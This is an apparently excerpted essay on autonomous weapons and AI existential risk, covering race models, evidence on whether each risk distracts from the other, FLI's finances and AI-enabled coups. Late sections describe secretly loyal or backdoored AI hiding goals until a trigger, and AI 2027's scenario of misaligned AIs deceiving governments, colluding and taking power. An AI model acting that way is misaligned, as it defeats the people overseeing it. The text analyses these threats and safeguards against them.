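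If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each can only weigh the average benefit of moving faster against the added risk of disaster. When every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best choice for both is a safety level of 1/(2*e*), capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chances of disaster. For the case where the teams know everything, these are averaged over all possible leads.

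| Enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

The difference comes from close races. When the lead is only 0.01 and enmity is 1, teams that know everything cut their safety to 0.01 or less, while teams that know nothing take precautions suited to an average race.

A weapons race could change several of the model's inputs. It would most plausibly raise enmity, since countries that build weapons against each other have more reason to fear each other's victory. Aguirre was already worried that talk of a rivalry between the United States and China encouraged people to see all AI as an arms race. In the model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster if the teams know everything, and 50 points if they know nothing. There could also be more teams, because a country that fears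 its rival's weapons may start its own AGI project. When enmity is 1 and the teams have no information, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

More military secrecy would have the opposite effect, as Bogosian had pointed out. But armies also spy on each other, so a weapons race might leave rivals knowing more about who is ahead. A treaty creates a similar problem if inspectors reveal how advanced each side is. A better treaty would have them check only whether each side obeys the rules. It could also require the same minimum level of safety from every team, which would remove the temptation to skimp on safety that drives the model.

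These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model every precaution slows development, whereas in practice some safety research makes a system more useful as well as safer. The modelled race also has a single finish line, unlike an arms race in drones, so the model can show only how a weapons race might influence a separate race to AGI. The size of that influence is unknown. Banning small anti-personnel drones might do little to reduce enmity between the United States and China if they kept competing over warships, satellites and every other military use of AI.

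### Must a good weapon be unpredictable?

One LessWrong reader told Aguirre that his essay would not affect their research because it identified no technical AI safety problem especially relevant to weapons. Aguirre suggested the problem of making weapons predictable to their commanders but not to an enemy. He asked whether designers could meet both needs or whether the two conflicted hopelessly, and thought the answer could matter in any world where many AI systems compete.

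Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with an example from computer security. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be hard to attack, treat every crash as a security problem. A crash proves that they were wrong about how the system behaves, so they may be wrong about its security too. A system is therefore hard to exploit when its designers understand it well. OpenBSD's developers use randomness only in narrow places where they know exactly what it does, such as choosing secret keys or memory locations, and do not randomise the code itself. Yudkowsky hoped that Aguirre could now "lay this research question to rest".

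A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with a probability of one third is impossible to predict on any given turn, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing the method. Similarly, a drone could take a random route to its destination while following fixed rules about what it may attack.

Fixed rules solve only part of Aguirre's problem. If an enemy learns that a drone will never fire at ambulances, it can paint its trucks to look like ambulances. The designers must then either accept that some trucks will escape or let the drone's software distinguish real ambulances from fake ones, which makes its behaviour harder to predict than under a fixed rule. Aguirre also had this conflict in mind, since he expected armies to prefer weapons that can improvise.

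Another LessWrong user questioned the example of OpenBSD. Crashes often reveal security holes in programs written in the language C, where one wrong memory address can corrupt others until an attacker controls the whole program, but they rarely do in most other languages. Someone else replied that in a safety-critical system, any behaviour the designers thought impossible is a serious warning, because it shows they misunderstood the system. This rule is sound for both weapons and AGI, but software engineers had learned it without studying weapons.

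Yudkowsky also wrote that he did not expect to work on AGI alignment in an adversarial environment unless "things are already far past having been lost". If a superintelligence is fighting its own designers, they have already failed to align it, and knowing how to build a less exploitable drone will not help them. Aguirre's question is more relevant if several AI systems, each serving a different country or company, try to exploit one another. Their designers would then face adversaries, as weapons designers do, even if every system was loyal to its owner.

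## 2023 to 2025: the opposite charge, and attempts to measure distraction

Before 2023, people who complained of distraction in this debate usually meant that killer robots were taking time and goodwill away from work on superintelligence. Then warnings of human extinction made front-page news, and critics began to complain instead that superintelligence was drawing attention away from the harms of existing AI. A few of these critics had autonomous weapons in mind. By 2025, several researchers had tried to find out whether such distraction was happening.

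### Extinction on the front pages

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make such systems possible, announced that he was leaving Google to criticise the industry freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading scientists.

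Critics answered within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a "rogue human" using AI would probably cause any given harm long before a rogue AI could. In June the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). The editors also thought that such talk encouraged nations to race each other, which could lead to new AI-powered weapons and catastrophic wars.

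*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. The article argues that if extinction becomes one of them, other problems, including the military misuse of AI, will get less attention.

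Richards and his co-authors added that work on known harms does not, in turn, hold back work on extinction. But if a parliament has time for ten bills, a bill on drones takes up a place just as a bill on superintelligence does. The asymmetry comes from two of their other beliefs, that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that solving present problems would help to prevent it anyway. Someone who rejects those beliefs can use their argument about finite attention against the weapons campaign.

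Most critics who called extinction a distraction had harms other than weapons in mind. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate security risks such as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted more attention for misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Her list, as reported there, does not include weapons, although Human Rights Watch had coordinated the campaign against killer robots.

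### Weapons as the neglected danger

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, did discuss weapons in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*. She argued that governments worried about lethal AI could adopt the ban that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already proposed, even if they did not believe that AI will one day destroy humanity. She also complained that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones draws money and legislators' attention to the hypothetical ones.

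Her argument is a good test of whether a government is sincere. A government that claims to fear killing by AI, but rejects a ban on machines that choose whom to kill, cannot say that nobody has offered it a remedy. The test doesn't work for a government that fears losing control of a system in a data centre, because a weapons ban would not restrain that system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* criticises the book for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and "structural violence" without separating them. A weapons ban would address only the first.

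The strongest statement of the charge that existential risk distracts from autonomous weapons came from machine-learning researchers. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Riley Simmons-Edler and three colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons had recently received "comparatively little attention" next to superintelligence, although the danger "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development". Their evidence was that academics had worried mainly about cybersecurity, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AGI while armies were already deploying new autonomous weapons in Ukraine; they did not measure attention.

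They granted, for the sake of argument, that the weapons would obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even so, they shared FLI's worry that replacing soldiers with machines would make wars more frequent. They argued that two well-armed powers might casually shoot at each other's machines until the fighting escalated, and that a weak country unable to deter an attacker by killing its soldiers might turn to terrorism against the attacker's civilians. Better engineering would not help, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

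Simmons-Edler and his colleagues are right that the case for extinction needs more steps than the case for robot wars. An argument with fewer assumptions is more likely to be right, but this doesn't make its subject more important. The ranking depends on how likely the extra steps are. Suppose there are four of them and the two cases are otherwise equally likely. If each extra step has an 80 percent chance of being true, all four have a 41 percent chance. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the wars would have to kill about 3.3 billion to match it in expected deaths. If each extra step has only a 20 percent chance, all four have a 0.16 percent chance, and wars that killed about 13 million people would match it.

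They also disagreed with Buolamwini about the remedy. They would have preferred a ban on weapons that decide to kill without direct human involvement, but thought the time for a complete ban was passing. In slides for a machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues gave a reason close to Bogosian's, which was that the weapons people manage to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and autonomous weapons are not inherently either. They proposed that armies send these weapons into battle only alongside people, that states agree on permitted levels of autonomy, and that independent watchdogs and journalists have access to the weapons. They also said universities should check military funding as carefully as they check money from industry.

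### Do the two dangers have the same remedies?

The most common reply to the reversed charge was that the same measures reduce both kinds of danger, so nobody needs to choose. An article in Time recommended independent audits of AI laboratories, human oversight of critical decisions, and avoiding very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons. Audits have already found bias in facial recognition, and they might one day detect a system evading human control. Richards and his co-authors accepted part of this reply, since they expected nearly everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

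The overlap is smaller for rules about computing power, one of the main proposals for slowing the development of superintelligence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported that the computer inside the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, performs up to 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion, so a limit on chips strict enough to hold back the largest AI models could leave such drones unaffected. They also warned that some policies against superintelligence would do harm beyond any distraction, because the restrictions on AI research that some prominent scientists were demanding would damage the field without stopping the weapons from spreading.

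*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) made a harsher accusation, that AI technologists use the "pretense of an AI arms race" and speculative existential risks to discard safety standards that engineers had developed for nuclear-age technology. It argues that many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use under those standards. This charge could hold even if attention weren't scarce, because a general could study autonomous weapons closely and still accept an unreliable one for fear that a rival would build a superintelligence first. Supporting the charge requires showing that officials relaxed particular standards for that reason.

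The older complaint had not gone away. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) objected that experts on military ethics focus narrowly on physical weapons and pay too little attention to loss of control. Its subject was military software that attacks computer networks, which a treaty on killer robots would probably not cover. This objection came within about a year of the opposite complaint by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, that superintelligence was crowding out weapons. Both could be right, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues meant people who study the dangers of AI in general, while the paper on cyber agents meant people who study war.

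AI safety may lack skilled people more than it lacks attention, and armies compete for the same people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the recruitment of civilian AI researchers into military programmes among the risks of autonomous weapons. If armies hire researchers who would otherwise have worked on alignment, weapons development itself draws people away from AI safety, and a campaign that limited the weapons might bring some of them back.

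### The "Distraction Argument", premise by premise

In January 2025, Torben Swoboda and six other philosophers and social scientists tried to restate the reversed charge as a checkable argument. Their paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructs it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which has an interest in showing that talk of extinction does not distract people.

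In their version, the first premise is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

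For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The same questions apply to the original charge that the weapons campaign distracts from the danger of superintelligence.

- *Hype and investment.* Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that warnings of extinction had caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. This effect is even less plausible for the weapons campaign, which wanted less investment in military AI. The war in Ukraine explains the growth of that investment better.
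- *Executives in charge of the debate.* Technology executives were prominent, but the paper attributes this to their existing wealth and power, and points out that industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. The effect fails for weapons too. Musk and other company founders signed letters, but diplomats and disarmament groups ran the talks.
- *Companies changing the subject.* The paper found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, for example, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. AI companies also had little reason to steer discussion towards weapons, at least until news coverage in February 2026 put some of them at the centre of that subject.
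- *Politicians looking the wrong way.* California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. For weapons, this effect exists to some extent. Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) celebrates the votes of 166 states in the UN, so governments were giving the subject some of their time. But the officials were mostly disarmament diplomats, and nobody has shown that they would otherwise have negotiated about superintelligence.

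The second premise is doubtful in both directions, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a laboratory that spends time on it has less time for work that would. A charity that works on both weapons and superintelligence has to decide how to divide its staff. Swoboda and colleagues still concluded that the claim of distraction was "largely unsupported".

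That is a fair verdict on the argument the philosophers reconstructed, but their reconstruction leaves out the most plausible mechanism, finite attention. Richards and his co-authors had relied on this mechanism, which requires neither scheming executives nor extra investment. The philosophers discuss the Richards article only as an argument that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They present scarcity of attention as the critics' mistaken assumption, rather than as a premise with its own evidence. Much of the paper's case that attention to present harms had held up also relies on a single source, data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023.

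### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the opposite charge on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

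Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

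If the extinction headlines distracted people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. The table gives the headlines' estimated effect in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

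| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
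| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up by one point and the rest not changing. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, though only one is statistically clear. In the exception, from the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance and would have been some evidence of distraction if it had held up, but it disappeared in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

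The article reports no results for autonomous weapons. The immediate harms it names are bias, misinformation, job losses and deepfake pornography, and it combines such harms into one category. People may think about weapons differently, since an armed robot resembles the machines in stories about extinction far more than a biased hiring program does. The article's regressions also test for an effect in only one direction. To test the older charge, someone would have to show people headlines about killer robots and then ask them about superintelligence.

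Participants could rate every danger highly because the rating scales did not make them choose. Legislators and foundations have to choose how to spend limited time and money, and the experiment measured public concern rather than those choices. Reading five headlines in a few minutes is also a much weaker influence than two years of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiment as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but the experiment cannot show that much. Hoes made a more careful claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

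The concern about institutions is harder to test in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. An official who writes such a plan can leave out a danger even if most voters care about it.

### Searches, laws and grants

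In late 2023, Grunewald looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction. He examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI critics, and grants, and made a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each piece of evidence was weak by itself, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that concern about extinction was drawing attention or resources away from present harms.

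On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. The British AI safety summit that November fits the charge better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald thought this was natural at an international meeting, because extinction would affect every country. But autonomous weapons are an international problem too, so his explanation works less well for them than for biased hiring software.

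The search data are more useful here because lethal autonomous weapons were one of his 14 topics. After adjusting for interest in AI as a whole, he estimated that when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, searches about the weapons rose by 0.1 standard deviations. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain.

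His simple comparison of averages points the other way. He compared the months between the launch of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings with the months after the warnings. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations and searches for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5, the largest fall of any topic. Grunewald wrote that interest in the weapons had been growing since the spring. The lower average and the growth can both be true if searches dropped sharply and then began to recover, but the average hardly supports his general conclusion in the case of weapons.

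Neither number settles whether warnings about extinction distracted people from autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine or a single news story about drones could have raised searches in the earlier months, in which case the later fall would have nothing to do with the warnings. Grunewald assumed in his statistical model that no hidden cause affects both subjects at once, and he admitted that this was probably false. Searches also measure curiosity, which may have little influence on ministers. Still, these are the only figures in this debate that measure public attention to autonomous weapons before and after the warnings.

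Grants for work on AI's present harms went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $110,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

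These grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but foundations often take many months to decide, so some may reflect priorities from before the warnings. None of the recipients in Grunewald's table is a weapons campaign. He himself noted that people who focus on present harms do not work much on autonomous weapons, whereas FLI does. Funding for research on biased algorithms can therefore grow while the weapons campaign gains nothing. The evidence on policy is also dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

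Grunewald came to doubt that the dispute about distraction was worth having. He wrote that people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about, and that people who disagreed about it were unlikely to settle what distracts from what. His argument holds for the last of the three conditions for distraction, the relative value of the work. Whether a donor moved money from one cause to the other is a separate question, which financial accounts can sometimes help to answer.

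### What the weapons money could buy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most informative case because it funds work on both autonomous weapons and AI existential risk. Its *Finances* page mentions a large, unconditional donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer. FLI was free to spend that money on either cause, so a dollar spent on a film about drones could have gone to alignment research, whereas a dollar from a government grant for disarmament could not.

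The table gives the Future of Life Institute's programme spending in millions of dollars, excluding management and fundraising. The 2022 figures come from its *2023 financial statement*, the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and the 2025 figures from its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*.

| Year | Grants to other organisations | Other programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
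| 2022 | 372.7 | 5.1 | 377.9 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 17.6 | 44.3 |

In 2022, unusually, FLI gave away far more than its income of $4.4 million. For every year, its statements of activities separate grants from other programmes but do not separate weapons from advanced AI, so they don't show what the weapons campaign cost. Some projects would be hard to assign to either category. In 2024, for example, FLI gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. The project covers military autonomy together with nuclear weapons, biology and cybersecurity, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024).

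One can still calculate an upper limit. The table below applies several possible values for the share spent on weapons work to FLI's 2025 programme spending, and assumes that a year of safety research costs $250,000, including salary, computing and overheads. The last column compares the weapons spending with an assumed round figure of $100 million a year for AI safety funding. There is no audited total because foundations, governments and AI companies fund safety work separately and define it differently.

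| Assumed share for weapons | Money | Years of research it could buy | Increase in a $100 million safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.2 million | 9 | 2.2% |
| 10% | $4.4 million | 18 | 4.4% |
| 25% | $11.1 million | 44 | 11% |
| 100% | $44.3 million | 177 | 44% |

The last row is an upper limit and is certainly too high, because FLI also campaigned on superintelligence in 2025. If weapons took a tenth of the budget, ending the weapons campaign could have paid for about 18 more researchers. That would matter to a small field, but if safety funding is really $1 billion a year, the money would increase it by less than 0.5%. FLI might also have spent the money on lobbying about superintelligence instead of research. Its programme spending grew by $28.5 million between 2024 and 2025, so even if a quarter of the 2025 total went to weapons, the remaining $33.2 million was more than twice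 what FLI spent on all its programmes in 2024.

Stop Killer Robots, the dedicated weapons campaign, has separate accounts. Its report for April 2024 to March 2025 has no audited total because the campaign published it before its audited financial statement was ready. At the rate used above, each million dollars of the campaign's budget would pay for four years of safety research, but only if its donors were willing to fund AI safety.

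The same sums show why losing a little money could matter more to the weapons campaign than to AI safety. If donors moved $2 million from a $100 million safety budget to a weapons campaign with a $4 million budget, safety funding would fall by 2 percent and the campaign's would grow by half. The reverse transfer would add 2 percent to the safety budget but halve the campaign's. Neither FLI's accounts nor Grunewald's grant data show that the campaign has lost money this way.

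## 2025 and 2026: armed machines as a means of seizing power

The problems of autonomous weapons and superintelligence would overlap if armed machines that need no human consent could help a small group, or an AI system, take power and keep it for good, since a permanent dystopia counts as an existential risk. A donor's accounts can't show this overlap, only how money was divided between the two. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify autonomous weapons as a misuse risk, because people choose to deploy them, and treat misaligned AI separately. But they add that most real risks will mix several causes. A robot army is an example, since it could serve either a human ruler or an AI with its own goals.

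### Soldiers can refuse

*Near-Term Risk*, a LessWrong post about Daniel Suarez's 2013 talk on drones and democracy, adds that soldiers can revolt but drones cannot, a point Suarez left out. A tyrant has to convince an army before it will turn on its own country. This protection is imperfect, since Hitler did convince people. But the post argues that it is unthinkable that American soldiers would decide one evening to murder everyone who opposed a tyrant, but not that a drone army would carry out such an order.

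A commenter replied that soldiers also commit crimes nobody ordered. Soldiers tortured and raped people in Vietnam, Bosnia and Iraq, and a drone would not do that out of boredom. An army could record every order it gave a drone, so the commenter wanted people to campaign for accountable drones rather than against autonomous ones. Someone else answered that soldiers do such things to people they regard as the enemy, and find it much harder to see their own countrymen that way. Records are also a weak defence against a coup, because if it succeeds, the courts that would examine them answer to the new ruler.

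Another commenter expected these drones to be so expensive that thousands of people would have to work on them. Factory workers and mechanics can strike or tell a journalist what they are building, so they would be a second check on a tyrant, but only as long as people do those jobs.

### How a coup without soldiers might work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what could happen once both checks are gone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assumed AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They stressed that these capabilities were far beyond those of AI in April 2025.

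They saw three reasons why such AI would make coups more likely. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could build in loyalties that nobody else can detect. And a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. They used these reasons to derive four ways to stage a coup with military AI.

| Route | What happens | Needs autonomous weapons already in the army? | Main safeguards proposed |
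|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command | The weapons obey one leader even when the order is illegal | Yes | Divide command among many officers; train the systems to obey the law |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at an AI developer hides a loyalty to himself in the software | Yes | Independent audits; several competing suppliers |
| Hacking | A group with far better hacking tools seizes some weapons and disables others | Yes | Use the best tools to secure military systems first |
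| Secret build-up | Automated laboratories and factories produce a private army | No | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |

A takeover through secretly loyal AI could begin years before an army buys any robots. A chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until one of them designed the software for military robots. That AI would have every opportunity to prepare the robots for the army's tests. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, but Forethought concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

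The plotters would not need the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some of them a few battalions were enough because they kept other units from intervening. Established democracies rarely have coups, since soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Davidson and his co-authors gave several reasons why a democracy might buy weapons that obey one person. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the army and can insist that its machines follow his orders. Programmers might not be able to specify in advance whom a machine should obey in a constitutional crisis, when courts and president disagree about what is legal. The threat of war could also lead a military to deploy a system before testing is finished. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves the legal judgement to a human operator. To prevent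 a coup, a machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is lawful, and generals may not want a weapon that can do that. Aguirre had described the same dilemma in 2020.

Dividing command avoids this problem because it relies on people to refuse. Suppose a coup requires 1,000 drones. If one general controls them all, he needs nobody's help. If each officer controls 50, he has to recruit 20 officers, any of whom might raise the alarm. If each has an 80 percent chance of joining him, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 join is about 1 percent. But if he has spent years promoting loyal officers, and each has a 98 percent chance of joining, the chance that all 20 do rises to 67 percent. How well divided command works therefore depends on how a country appoints its officers, as it does in human armies.

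Forethought also suggests a hard-coded off-switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. It tentatively suggests a ban on firing autonomous weapons at a country's own citizens, which would leave only human troops to deal with an uprising. But whoever holds the off-switch could turn off forces that might have stopped a coup, and an enemy who found it could disarm the country, so control of the switch would need to be divided too.

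Most of these measures are easier to obtain than a treaty because a government can adopt them without asking its rivals. Splitting command of its drones among officers, for example, would barely weaken it in a war. But the person the measures are meant to restrain may have the power to abolish them. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but they think that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that even removable safeguards would therefore prevent some coups.

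A treaty could help prevent coups, even though it is usually justified on humanitarian grounds. Three of the four routes depend on autonomous weapons already in service, and a coup needs anti-personnel weapons, the kind FLI most wants to prohibit, rather than systems such as a ship's missile defence. But a treaty would do nothing about a secret private army, or about coups in which AI only helps with propaganda, strategy or hacking. In one of Forethought's examples, officers planning a coup hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

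One opponent of a ban had reached a related conclusion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He still thought autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm, but he wanted the debate to move from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power.

### Amodei's drone army

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it caused a great stir on social media, although he had been warning of catastrophic risks for years. The essay describes a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful AI. Amodei wrote that such a swarm could defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around.

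His reasoning, like the 2013 post, started from the premise that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that people are often willing to be inhumane only up to a point. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. By March he was speaking of a single leader commanding 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

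Ten million drones is a more realistic number than it sounds. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small explosive drones in 2025 alone, and at the $500 each that Jajcay reported, 10 million would cost $5 billion. But Amodei noted that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous, so they still needed large numbers of pilots, who can refuse orders. Following every citizen would also be much harder than attacking a city. A small drone's battery lasts well under an hour, so watching one person all day would take dozens of flights. A government could track people far more cheaply with cameras and phone records.

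Amodei considered two reasons the danger might be exaggerated. First, a country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against an invading drone swarm. He was not sure this would work, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, and because a government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over drones. Second, defenders would have drones too, but he argued that they would need equally powerful AI to build good enough ones. If each generation of AI helps design the next, the leading country could pull further ahead, leaving nobody else able to match its drones.

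He therefore wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI but also to limit what they do with it. He saw no way to hold off autocracies without arming democracies in this way and denying China advanced chips. He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but found autonomous weapons a harder case because they had legitimate uses in defending countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan. For these weapons, he called for great caution and for oversight that might include branches of government other than the executive. He hoped democracies could later turn their own limits into an international taboo, under which certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity.

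However, weapons built to defend against a foreign dictator are also the tool a domestic one would need to seize power. Amodei acknowledged this, and compared AI in democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. If a country rushes to build the drone army and writes the rules afterwards, it has a period with the weapons and no safeguards, which is when Forethought would expect a coup to be easiest. Hostility between rival countries would also give them less reason to take precautions, as in the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

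The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic, Amodei's company, of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would hurt competitors with open models, and that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation. Amodei rejects the accusation. Anthropic does have an interest in the subject, since it supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Amodei lists AI companies among those who might seize power. But the argument about disobedient soldiers doesn't depend on his honesty, and an anonymous forum member with nothing to sell had made it thirteen years earlier.

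### An AI with an army

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the one where the AI race continues, AI takes power itself instead of following a human's orders. A misaligned system at the leading American company becomes the government's trusted adviser, while China has a misaligned system of its own. Each country fears what the other's AI is building, and this fear justifies filling new industrial zones with robot factories and producing weapons at enormous speed. The two systems then arrange a peace agreement that puts a successor they designed together in control on both sides. In 2030 this successor kills most people with engineered pathogens, and drones hunt down the survivors.

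In *AI 2027*, governments willingly build an army for reasons that look sound at the time, and the AI only has to encourage them. A treaty that eased the arms race would therefore remove much of the excuse for the build-up. But autonomous weapons do little of the killing in the story. The robots matter mainly because they can run factories and power stations, so the AI no longer needs people, and no proposed weapons treaty covers factory robots. *AI 2027* is also a forecast written as a story, so it shows that the steps can fit together but is not evidence that they are likely.

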